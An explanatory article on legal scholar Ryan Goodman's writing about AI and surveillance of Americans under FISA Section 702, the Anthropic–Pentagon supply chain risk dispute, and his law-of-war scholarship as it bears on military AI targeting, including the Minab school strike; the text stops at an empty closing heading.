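# Ryan Goodman on AI, National Security and International Law

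## Ryan Goodman's career and his published record on AI

Ryan Goodman is an American legal scholar who works on national security law, human rights and the law of war. He is a professor at New York University School of Law, where he co-directs the Reiss Center on Law and Security. He is also founding co-editor-in-chief of Just Security, an online journal of national security law and policy. In 2015 and 2016 he was a lawyer at the US Department of Defense.

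Goodman's views on AI are of interest mainly because of this background. Armed forces use AI to find targets, and intelligence agencies can use it to analyse far more personal data than human analysts could. Both uses raise legal questions close to those he has worked on throughout his career. However, he has written little about AI himself. Just Security has published well over a hundred articles on the subject since 2020, and one of them has his byline.

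The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, is the set of international rules on how the parties to a war may fight it. An autonomous weapon, such as a drone that picks out and strikes vehicles by itself, selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. An AI decision-support system analyses data and proposes targets or actions, but the decision formally stays with a person. A program that gives an officer a ranked list of buildings to bomb is decision support, even if the officer approves each building within seconds.

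### From Yale to the Pentagon

Goodman studied government and philosophy at the University of Texas at Austin, then earned a law degree in 1999 and a doctorate in sociology in 2001, both at Yale. He taught at Harvard Law School from 2002 and received tenure in 2006, as Jiang reported in *HLS Prof To Leave Harvard for NYU* (2009). At Harvard he directed the Human Rights Program and was the first holder of the Rita E. Hauser chair in human rights and humanitarian law. He moved to New York University in autumn 2009.

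Much of his scholarship deals with how international law changes the behaviour of states. His book on the subject with the legal scholar Derek Jinks, *Socializing States* (2013), won the annual book award of the American Society of International Law. He has also written on war, including the detention of civilians and the power to kill or capture enemy fighters. According to his official Reiss Center on Law and Security biography, *Ryan Goodman*, the US Supreme Court relied on his amicus briefs (arguments that someone outside a case submits to the judges) in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld*, which overturned the government's system of military commissions, and *Lawrence v. Texas*, which struck down a law against sodomy.

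Goodman began his year at the Pentagon on 1 September 2015 as Special Counsel to the General Counsel of the Department of Defense. *Ryan Goodman to Work at DoD for One Year* (2015), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, had reported the appointment that July. The General Counsel is the department's chief legal officer, whose office advises the Secretary of Defense and other senior officials. In June 2015 the office had issued the department's *Law of War Manual*, which explains in more than a thousand pages how the Pentagon interprets the law of armed conflict.

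Goodman's job was to "focus primarily on national security law and law of armed conflict", according to NYU Law's *Ryan Goodman to serve in Department of Defense Office of General Counsel*. He had worked at the State Department earlier in his career, as NYU Law's *Capital News* noted when he took his leave. Oona Hathaway, a law professor at Yale, also held the position under President Obama.

His official biographies give the title and years of his Pentagon post without describing specific matters he handled. The department had had a directive on autonomous weapons since 2012, and he may have handled questions about it, but nothing in the biographies connects him with it. The post is good evidence that he knows from the inside how the Pentagon gets its legal advice, but not that he advised on AI.

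After working at the Pentagon, Goodman returned to New York University. The law school's Reiss Center on Law and Security, a research institute, dates from 2003 and took its current name in 2018, according to its *Mission*. Goodman and Andrew Weissmann are its faculty co-directors. Weissmann is a former general counsel of the FBI and was a lead prosecutor in Special Counsel Robert Mueller's investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election. He also co-wrote Goodman's one signed article on AI in the journal.

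### Just Security

Goodman co-founded Just Security in 2013, and it began publishing that September. Harold Koh, a former dean of Yale Law School and the State Department's top lawyer in Obama's first term, was a founding editor. Goodman told Orey in *Broadening the Conversation* (2022) that Just Security's main aim was to "broaden the conversation" about national security by including a wider range of perspectives.

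Much of the early coverage was about American drone strikes. Human rights scholars and advocates wrote about civilian deaths and questioned whether the strikes were lawful, and a Somali human rights group published an article on behalf of people harmed by suspected strikes. Koh, also writing in the journal, credited Obama with clarifying the standards for using drones and asked for more transparency. Orey is the law school's public affairs director and his article is friendly, so its testimonials carry less weight than its details about how the journal works.

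*Just Security* has been based at the Reiss Center on Law and Security since 2018, and the center describes it as editorially independent. The journal is funded by readers and donors, and stated in an undated appeal for gifts that it receives "zero corporate, government, or advertising dollars". Donors can direct their whole gift to the journal by writing in its name on the law school's website. Readers can also pay for a subscription on the newsletter platform Substack, although the editors aim to keep everything free to read. The refusal of corporate and government money matters because the journal publishes on AI companies and on the government agencies that buy from them. The appeal does not identify the donors, whether private individuals or foundations.

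Tess Bridgeman has been co-editor-in-chief with Goodman since 2020. She was previously deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council and an associate counsel to President Obama. In 2022 they led two full-time editors, a larger group of part-time contributors and 21 student editors from New York University and Yale. Part of their work is deciding what to cover and how quickly. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, they published more than 20 articles in two weeks and fast-tracked some submissions.

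Both editors also write, conduct interviews, and deal with journalists, policymakers and members of Congress. When the journal opened its Substack in April 2025, Goodman and Bridgeman said in *What to Expect from Just Security* that Goodman would write a newsletter at least twice a week about litigation against the Trump administration's executive actions. There were more than 190 such cases at the time.

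### What he has published about AI

Just Security's catalogue of its articles, podcasts and other resources on AI had more than 180 entries on 29 November 2026, the oldest from August 2020 and the newest from 2 November 2026. Goodman has a byline on one, *Claude and the Constitution*, dated 27 March 2026, in which he and Weissmann proposed questions for members of Congress to ask about AI and the surveillance of Americans. Bridgeman has two bylines. In September 2024 she wrote about the responsible use of military AI with Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has written and edited much of the journal's AI coverage. In March 2026 she wrote alone about the Pentagon's action against the AI company Anthropic.

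Goodman and Weissmann had used the same form in 2021, when they published suggested questions for the FBI's director the day before he was due to testify to a House committee about the January 6 attack on the Capitol. Their article on AI reads more like a continuation of their work helping Congress question the executive branch than the start of a programme of research on AI.

Outside the catalogue there is little. Goodman's author page, Just Security's *Ryan Goodman*, has a list of seven areas of expertise:

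- democracy
- the rule of law
- national security law
- international law
- the law of armed conflict
- the use of force
- human rights law

AI is not among them. The page also lists his work as a legal analyst for CNN and his appearances on *60 Minutes* and NPR, but does not connect any of these to AI.

In *Former FBI General Counsel Weissmann on FISA Reforms*, an interview from April 2026, Goodman asked Weissmann about Section 702, the part of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act that allows warrantless collection of the communications of foreigners abroad. The collection also sweeps in Americans' messages, and Congress was deciding whether the FBI should need a warrant to look for them. Weissmann argued that older doctrine on searches, which courts developed with the search of a home in mind, fits badly when the government collects tens of millions of communications and goes back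 to them later. He also worried about efforts to make all government databases searchable together. Neither man raised AI, though it would have been an obvious next topic and they had published their article on it only weeks earlier.

Goodman and Bridgeman also interviewed Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, for the journal's podcast in September 2025, shortly after she presented a national security plan that included winning "the global tech race". The episode description, Just Security's *Sen. Elissa Slotkin on a New Vision for American National Security*, lists topics from economic security and competition with China to the domestic use of the military, and Just Security added a link to its AI archive in the show notes. The link makes it likely that technology came up, but neither it nor the description shows that Goodman expressed a view on AI.

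His newsletters follow the same pattern. The one he launched through the journal covers court cases against the administration. He also has a Substack, *Goodman's GoodLaw*, with more than 5,000 subscribers, and he introduces it by citing his editorship, professorship and Pentagon post. The count of one article covers only the AI catalogue of his own journal, so it may not be all he has written on technology. He also has a contributor page at Tech Policy Press, a separate outlet devoted to technology policy.

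### Whose opinion an article expresses

Goodman has published little on AI under his own name, while the journal has published a great deal. Editors shape a publication, but his role differs from text to text, so some texts are stronger evidence of his views than others.

The works Goodman signed express his own opinion, or a joint opinion where he had a co-author. These include *Claude and the Constitution*, his books and his articles on the law of armed conflict.

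Goodman's editorial introductions, his questions to guests, and announcements such as the one for the journal's AI initiative in 2025 are evidence of which subjects he considers important, but they should not be taken as his opinions. In the April 2026 interview, for example, he set out the argument that a warrant requirement would slow down urgent national security investigations, then told Weissmann, "I'm not articulating my own view on that." In his written introduction, he referred readers to competing analyses by other contributors.

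Other people's articles in Just Security are their own opinions, not Goodman's. The journal's description of itself, reproduced in Policy Commons' *Just Security*, includes a notice that the views on the site are "attributable to their individual authors". This applies even to his closest colleagues, including his fellow editor-in-chief and a founding editor of the journal, who were among the writers of two articles it ran in early March 2026 on the Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic. Such a designation is a government finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, and it can exclude the supplier from defence work. Bridgeman wrote one article, and Koh and three co-authors wrote the other, whose title includes the words "Pretextual Designation and Unlawful Punishment".

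A few entries in the catalogue are bylined only with the journal's name. One collects experts' reactions to the October 2024 national security memorandum on AI, a presidential directive to US agencies. As co-editor-in-chief, Goodman shares responsibility for publishing such a piece, but the opinions in it are the experts' own.

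## His questions to Congress about AI and surveillance of Americans

*Claude and the Constitution*, Goodman and Weissmann's March 2026 article in Just Security, contains 37 questions under seven headings, with short passages of law and fact between them. Congress was about to decide whether to renew Section 702, and Goodman and Weissmann wanted members to ask executive branch officials these questions. They thought journalists and the public should demand answers too.

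### How Section 702 works

Intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications under Section 702 by requiring American phone, email and cloud companies to hand them over. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the scope of the collection once a year, in what the law calls a certification, but no judge approves the individual targets. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

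If an agency targets an arms dealer in Dubai, it also receives the emails that a shipping clerk in Ohio sent him. The FBI can then search the collected messages for the clerk's name, and members of Congress disagree about whether that search should require a warrant. In 2024 Congress wrote the FBI's internal approval procedures for such searches into law. By the FBI's count, the number of searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025.

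### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, the Anthropic AI model in the article's title, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

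Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree. The company refused on 26 February. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

The Pentagon had a reasonable case for wanting different terms. Armed forces need to know their software will work during an operation, and Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected to a vendor that "reserves control over lawful military uses" of its technology. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. This made Michael doubt that the software would keep working, according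 to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding. Leaving surveillance policy to a supplier's terms of service also raises a democratic objection, since voters have no say in those terms and the company can change them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military makes military decisions, but he and the Pentagon disagreed about whether existing law gives Americans enough protection once AI can do the analysis. If the law does, "all lawful uses" is a fairly safe contract term. Amodei thought the law had not caught up with AI, and many of Goodman and Weissmann's questions would help Congress find out whether he was right.

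### What the authors wanted to know

Goodman and Weissmann did not want Section 702 to lapse. They wrote that in their government experience it had been an "indispensable national security tool", but they acknowledged long-standing privacy concerns. They called for closer scrutiny in 2026 because the government was rapidly expanding its use of AI in surveillance and people had grown more distrustful of the administration. Courts, they wrote, had repeatedly found that the administration had violated Americans' rights to free expression and privacy.

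The concern about AI would apply under any president and calls for lasting rules, while distrust of one administration mainly justifies disclosure and close oversight. The questions serve both purposes, and several do not mention AI.

| Heading | Questions | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Defense Department surveillance | 7 | Whether the Pentagon would use AI to watch Americans, and on what authority |
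| The Fourth Amendment | 4 | Whether AI analysis and collection of personal data are constitutional |
| Other regulatory and legal standards | 7 | Data the military buys, and how often it searches phone locations |
| OpenAI's contract and government surveillance | 5 | What the contract's limits mean |
| Changes to legal and policy limits | 6 | New guidance, legal opinions and programmes since January 2025 |
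| The president's Article II authority | 4 | Surveillance without a statute |
| Surveillance operations generally | 4 | Monitoring of protesters and politicians, and warrantless searches |

### From GPS trackers to purchased data

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. Watching someone on a public street has traditionally not counted as a search, because any passer-by could do the same. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police put a GPS tracker on a suspect's car and recorded its movements for four weeks, learning far more than any passer-by normally would. The Supreme Court ruled that this was a search because officers had physically intruded on his property. Justice Sonia Sotomayor went further in a separate opinion, which Goodman and Weissmann quote. She wrote that GPS monitoring creates a record of a person's public movements that reveals a lot about their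 family, politics, work, religion and sex life.

The Court adopted her point in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The FBI had obtained months of phone company records showing where a suspect's phone had been, and the Court held that the FBI needed a warrant. Customers kept their expectation of privacy even though the phone company had created the records for commercial purposes. The Court wrote that time-stamped location data offers "an intimate window into a person's life".

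Goodman and Weissmann use a statement by Amodei to apply this reasoning to AI. He pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Intelligence agencies call such data commercially available information. A single record may be harmless, but Amodei warned that AI can assemble scattered records into a "comprehensive picture of any person's life", automatically and on a massive scale. Goodman and Weissmann ask whether assembling records this way raises Fourth Amendment concerns under *Jones* and *Carpenter*, and whether any agency has written a legal analysis of it.

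Location data shows how separate records can be assembled into a profile. Suppose a broker sells an agency the position of every phone in a city every 15 minutes, without the owners' names. Each phone produces about 8,600 records in three months. A single record of a phone at a pharmacy at 10:15 reveals almost nothing, but software can use the full set to find the address where the phone is kept at night, and a property register may supply the owner's name. Weekday locations point to an employer. Visits to a clinic, a mosque and a political party's office suggest the owner's health, religion and politics, and phones that are often nearby in the evening may belong to friends. An AI system could do for a million people what an analyst could do by hand for one suspect, and it could write a summary of each person.

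If the FBI demanded those three months of records from a phone company, *Carpenter* would normally require a warrant. It is much less clear whether an agency needs one to buy them. The phone companies in *Carpenter* had to obey court orders, whereas a broker sells willingly and the phone's owner may have accepted an app's terms. A government lawyer could therefore argue that an agency may buy what any advertiser can buy. The Court also described its decision as narrow. But the owner's privacy interest is in the record of his movements, which is just as revealing if the government pays for it. Goodman and Weissmann's question is a good one because *Carpenter* supports both arguments and does not settle it.

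It is also unclear whether analysis can be a search when the government already holds the data lawfully. Weissmann argued in his April interview with Goodman that possessing data does not let the government use it without limit. If a warrant allows agents to search a laptop for items A, B and C, they may not look for D, even though the laptop is in their office. He was talking about electronic searches and Section 702, but the same reasoning could support limits on AI analysis. The reasoning fits purchased data less well, because no judge has approved the purchase or limited what the agency may look for.

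Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave a harder example in a court declaration. He suggested that AI could combine millions of public camera feeds to track a whole population in real time, but acknowledged that people generally have no expectation of privacy in public. Goodman and Weissmann also ask whether the Pentagon would use AI to collect information as well as analyse it. The Fourth Amendment can apply to a private company that gathers information as the government's agent, so collection by a company's AI might raise separate constitutional problems.

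In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that its staff had received permission to search US phone-location data five times in two and a half years. Goodman and his co-authors ask how often this has happened since, and whether the Pentagon would tell Congress immediately if the rate rose significantly. Officials could answer these questions without resolving what *Carpenter* means. But Congress would have to define "search" carefully, because one instruction to an AI system could cover every phone in the database.

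### OpenAI's contract

By 2 March 2026, OpenAI had agreed to supply the Pentagon with AI for classified systems. Its contract included limits on surveillance, and Goodman and Weissmann focus on two words in those limits.

One clause prohibits "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The authors ask what "unconstrained" means. On a strict reading, the clause permits a great deal of monitoring as long as some legal rule constrains it. Another provision bars the system from being "intentionally used for domestic surveillance", and the authors ask which uses, intentional or not, it would still permit. Under Section 702, an agency that asks an AI system to summarise a foreign target's messages will also process messages from Americans, and could say that it did not intend to monitor them.

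However, the Pentagon also stated its understanding that the contract's limits prohibit deliberate tracking of Americans through purchased personal data, the practice Amodei had singled out. If the Pentagon keeps to this, the contract provides a protection that the courts have not clearly established. Goodman and Weissmann quote the passage and ask how the ban on domestic surveillance fits with a clause that allows some domestic law enforcement uses. That clause refers to the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts using the military to enforce domestic law.

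One of their questions rests on a doubtful reading of the contract. They ask what conditions are necessary to comply with "the Fourth Amendment requirements" of a "defined foreign intelligence purpose". The contract lists the Fourth Amendment, several statutes, an executive order and "applicable DoD directives requiring a defined foreign intelligence purpose". The words from "requiring" onward most naturally describe only the directives. An official could therefore reply that the Fourth Amendment contains no such requirement and avoid the substance of the question. It would be better to ask which directives apply, how they define the purpose and whether the Pentagon can change them on its own. Their next question, whether collecting information about "antifa" would count as a foreign intelligence purpose, works on either reading.

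### Surveillance without a statute

Presidents have sometimes claimed that their powers under Article II of the Constitution include intelligence gathering that Congress has not authorised. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush approved intercepting some international communications without the court orders that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act required.

Goodman and Weissmann ask whether the Trump administration believes it could run an equivalent of Section 702 on the president's authority alone, including after the statute expires. They ask whether it has carried out any warrantless surveillance on this basis since 20 January 2025. They also ask whether it accepts Section 109 of the surveillance act as constitutional and binding. That section makes it unlawful for officials to conduct electronic surveillance unless a statute authorises it.

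Congress needs these answers before it can judge the value of any reform. If the administration thinks it can carry on without Section 702, a warrant requirement in the renewed law may have little effect on what it does.

### The case for separating AI from renewal

Supporters of a clean renewal, without new conditions, emphasise the harm that losing or weakening the programme would do. The Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA director warned Congress in November 2026 that delay would endanger people at home and troops abroad. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, the government has also said that more than 60% of the President's Daily Brief, his daily intelligence summary, relies on Section 702. The fall in FBI searches since 2022 also helps their case, because it suggests that tighter rules can work without a warrant requirement.

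Goodman and Weissmann agree that the programme is valuable, so their dispute with this group is mainly about conditions. In April Weissmann argued that the courts could handle more applications. Robert Mueller's investigation obtained 230 orders for electronic records in about 18 months under a standard lower than probable cause, and one judge handled them alongside her other work. Weissmann thought a similar standard could be a workable check on Section 702 searches. This compromise is less demanding for the FBI than *Carpenter*, in which the Supreme Court found that kind of order insufficient for obtaining months of location records. When Goodman asked whether warrants might also protect later prosecutions, Weissmann agreed that agents should get a warrant if they can.

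Lawmakers also have reason to debate data purchases separately. Section 702 does not authorise them, and only four of the 37 questions mention it by name. A lawmaker could support strict limits on data brokers and still think it reckless to endanger a foreign intelligence programme to get them. But agencies may be able to use one source in place of the other. If the FBI needed a warrant to read an American's messages in the Section 702 database, it might learn much of what it wanted from purchased records. In November, more than 25 civil society groups asked Congress both to require court orders for searches and to close what they call the data broker loophole. On balance, linking the two issues makes sense as a way to get answers from officials, but the link is a weaker reason to let Section 702 expire.

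### The lapse of Section 702

The article gave 20 April 2026 as the expiry date for Section 702. Congress postponed the expiry, first to 30 April and eventually to 12 June. *FISA spy tool to lapse June 12 unless deal can get done* (Bullis, 2026) reported that by early June a bipartisan deal had run into trouble in the Senate, where seven Republicans voted to block debate on it. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that the law then lost much of its Democratic support because Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, to lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June.

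Collection continued after the lapse because the surveillance court had approved a new one-year certification in March, which the agencies can use until 17 March 2027. The administration therefore did not have to say whether it would rely on the president's own powers.

In November senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were pushing to renew the law before the new Congress took office. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, opposed renewal unless Congress also passed major reforms. Some supporters hoped to attach renewal to the annual defence bill, but as of 18 November negotiators had not decided whether to include it.

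### Two rulings on the Anthropic designation

Anthropic's lawsuits went to separate courts because Hegseth had used separate laws. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, set aside the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252. That law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could access or alter Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it. She noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising the government. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

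On 25 September a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines risk more broadly. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny. The majority thought the Pentagon had enough reason for concern because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

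The different definitions explain part of the split, and the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the judges disagreed on motive. Lin thought the government was punishing criticism, while the majority thought it had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. Koh and his co-authors had taken a view close to Lin's in March, when they called the designation pretextual.

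On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude stands. Neither court decided whether the Pentagon could lawfully use AI for mass surveillance of Americans.

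### Which questions have answers

It is unclear whether any member of Congress has put Goodman and Weissmann's questions to an official. Public documents contain partial answers to a few of them. For example, the FBI's figures show that it continued to search Section 702 data for Americans' communications in 2025, but they don't show what each search was for.

The questions about AI are harder to answer from outside. The authors ask whether the surveillance court has received a full description of the AI systems in the Section 702 programme, but the order behind the March certification is not public. They also ask how the administration seeks to use Claude to watch Americans. Anthropic could not answer that because, according to Lin's order, it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. Only the government has that information, which is a good reason for Congress to ask for it. Faiza Patel took up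 AI surveillance again in Just Security in July 2026.

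## His work on the law of armed conflict and its bearing on military AI

Goodman does not appear to have published anything specifically on autonomous weapons. Just Security's AI archive has articles on them from 2021 onward, but none carries his byline. He came closest in a 2013 op-ed on strikes by drones that human operators flew remotely. In it, he argued that the Obama White House had misread the law on killing people whom US forces could capture.

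The law of armed conflict applies to an attack whatever technology the attacker uses. Goodman has written in detail about three questions that any military AI system raises: when soldiers may kill an enemy they could capture, whether they may bomb the businesses that finance a war, and what they must assume when they are unsure whether a target is civilian.

### Killing an enemy who could be captured

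On the traditional view, soldiers may kill an enemy fighter at any time unless he surrenders or is out of action. In *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants*, Goodman (2013) argued for a narrow exception, under which attackers may not kill a fighter if they can capture him just as effectively without endangering themselves, or if a wound would stop him. He later called this the "lesser evil" rule in Lawfare, a national security law journal.

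In one of his examples, a special forces unit finds an enemy commander in the shower with his back turned. The soldiers could easily seize him, but they shoot him in the head. In another, officials conclude that capturing a man would be militarily easier than killing him, but they order his death because holding him prisoner would harm diplomatic relations.

Goodman based the rule mainly on Article 35 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The article prohibits methods of warfare that cause "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", and he argued that the states negotiating it understood this to include unnecessary killing. A 1973 expert report for the International Committee of the Red Cross had stated the rule in almost the same words as his. Colonel Hays Parks, a leading American critic of the rule, had pointed out that a 126-page US report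 on the negotiations never mentioned it. Goodman replied that the US report was about a 1974 conference, not the experts' 1973 meeting, and that Parks had apparently confused the two.

He also conceded that the treaty does not state the rule expressly, and that there is arguably too little state practice to make it customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Armies often prefer to take prisoners, but critics regard this as a policy choice. Corn, Blank and colleagues, in *Capture Instead of Kill*, accused Goodman of conflating law and policy. Michael Schmitt, a prominent scholar of the law of war, had already noted that the treaty requires attackers to choose the target that least endangers civilians but has no equivalent provision for combatants. Schmitt answered Goodman in the same journal issue, in *Wound, capture, or kill* (2013).

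Goodman stood by his claim, and the dispute remains open. His evidence on the negotiations is strong, but it concerns a treaty the United States has not joined. The rule would bind American forces only if it were also customary law, and that is the weakest part of his case.

Goodman has not applied the rule to autonomous weapons, but it would probably apply to the decision to send one. A drone that carries only explosives cannot take prisoners, so a commander who launches it has already ruled out capture. Goodman suggested in his article that the law could hold planners to a higher standard than soldiers in the middle of a fight, which lends this reading some support. The rule would change little in most remote strikes, because capturing the target would mean sending troops into danger. It could matter in a case he raised about Yemen, where a government might ask the CIA to bomb a militant's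 house even though local forces could easily arrest him.

### Bombing the businesses that finance a war

Besides enemy fighters, armed forces may attack only military objectives, which are objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. A weapons depot clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether an oil field qualifies on the ground that its revenue funds the fighting. NYU Law's *Moving Targets* explains that this question became pressing in the war against Islamic State, which used oil money to pay fighters and buy supplies.

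Goodman's 2016 article on these "war-sustaining" targets, in the *American Journal of International Law*, largely supported the US government's position. He argued that the law does not categorically prohibit attacks on them. He wrote the article in a personal capacity while working at the Pentagon, as a Just Security post noted at the time.

The main objection is that the argument has no obvious stopping point, since almost any profitable business helps to pay for a war through taxes. Goodman recognised this danger and wanted lawyers to work on limits. Others disagree with his history. Lawfare's *The Al-Mayadeen Prison Bombing and the Problem of War-Sustaining Targets* traces the theory's first formal development to US Navy and Air Force manuals of the 1980s and 1990s, and finds that the Pentagon has at times been ambiguous about whether the theory fits Additional Protocol I. The debate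 has continued, and *The Dangerous Rise of "Dual-Use" Objects in War* (Hathaway, Khan and Revkin, 2025) includes war-sustaining objects in its proposals for legal reform.

The breadth of the definition matters more when software searches for targets. An analyst who accepts the war-sustaining theory might propose a few refineries, but an AI decision-support system given the same instructions could list every fuel depot, bank and market in a region. This is an inference from the rule, and Goodman has not made the point. The theory could also affect attacks on data centres. Schmitt and two different co-authors wrote three articles on such attacks for Just Security in 2026. A data centre that runs targeting software would probably be a military objective on any view, but one that only earns money for a government at war would qualify only under something like the theory Goodman defended.

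### The presumption of civilian status

The Pentagon wrote in its 2015 *Law of War Manual* that under customary law "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects". Additional Protocol I instead requires attackers, in case of doubt, to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a house, school or place of worship is not in military use. Goodman criticized the Pentagon's position in February 2022 in *Clear Error in the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, the first article in a Just Security project on the manual.

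Much of Goodman's argument concerned the Pentagon's footnotes. He showed that the two works cited there discussed only the presumption for objects, not the one for people. The American delegation in the 1970s had drawn the same distinction, supporting a presumption for people but questioning whether a soldier under fire could give a building the benefit of the doubt. One of the cited works also quoted only half of a sentence from the Red Cross commentary. The omitted half explained that armies had too often "shot first and asked questions later".

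He traced the error to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers. In their 1982 and 1985 reviews of the treaty, they had assumed that the presumption would forbid an attack whenever any doubt remained. Goodman agreed that such a rule would be unreasonable in war, but argued that they had misread the presumption, because an attacker can overcome it with enough evidence. The US Air Force had printed nearly the same presumption for objects in a 1976 pamphlet, and the Army and Marine Corps already followed it in practice.

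In July 2023, the Pentagon changed its position to require commanders to presume that a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates a military objective, according to *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024). Commanders may still attack "even if they have some doubt", provided they act in good faith and take feasible precautions to verify the target. Goodman had proposed that the Pentagon accept the presumption as customary law and suggested several possible tests for overcoming it, including the balance of probabilities. The Pentagon accepted a legal duty but set no fixed standard of proof.

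The revision drew some criticism. In *2023 DoD Manual Revision – The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* (Articles of War, 2023), Nasu and Watts objected to calling the requirement a presumption. Some critics doubted that the treaty rules had become customary law, and others feared that American forces would become too cautious. In *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual* (2023), Voss thought the changes significant but confusing to implement.

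Goodman deserves part of the credit for the change. In March 2022, a month after his article appeared, the Pentagon's general counsel promised Congress a review. In February 2023, two Democrats in Congress sent her eight proposals for the manual. The proposals came mainly from press reports and Just Security posts, according to *2023 DOD Manual Revision – Practical Concerns* in Articles of War. But other scholars, including Hathaway and Schmitt, had made the same criticism in Just Security in 2016.

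The missing standard of proof will matter for software that reports its findings as probabilities. Suppose a system gives a building a 60% chance of being an enemy headquarters. That would satisfy a balance of probabilities if the estimate is sound. But under the revised manual, the commander must also consider how much time there is to check and what a mistake would do to civilians. A score of 60% might justify firing at an isolated hut during an ambush, but not bombing an apartment block after a week of planning. Goodman's article does not discuss AI, so this too is an inference.

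### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, three missiles hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab during morning classes. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The New York Times (2026) reported that satellite images showed the building had been fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016 and had gained public entrances, a sports field and blue and pink walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency nevertheless labelled it a military target in the data it sent to Central Command, which was running the war.

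An American analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, according to a Chinese summary of US press reports, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had also ignored repeated, more general alerts to re-check old target data, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

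Death tolls for the Minab strike range from 156 to at least 175. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including more than 120 children. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). *When Intelligence Fails*, Joseph Orenstein's March legal analysis for Just Security, gave a figure of at least 165 schoolchildren, teachers and parents. A letter from more than 100 legal experts, covered by Middle East Eye, gave a figure of at least 175. The UN and Amnesty counts nearly match, so a figure near 157 is the most credible. Reports of about 120 deaths refer only to children.

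### AI's role in the strike

In March, officials thought it unlikely that an AI system had caused the error, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people. But by September, investigators had listed excessive reliance on AI among the causes. Some Central Command staff had expected Palantir's Maven Smart System, an AI decision-support system, to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, as 凤凰网 also reported.

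In October, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed that a human had made the final decision, but the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry. The Decoder reported that Claude was part of Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. Anthropic's refusal to allow fully autonomous weapons would not have ruled out this use if people approved the strikes.

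These accounts are largely compatible. People failed to update the data, and some of their colleagues relied on software to flag the problem. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The expansion is sensible if the software compares old records with new images, which some staff seem to have assumed it already did.

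### What the law required at Minab

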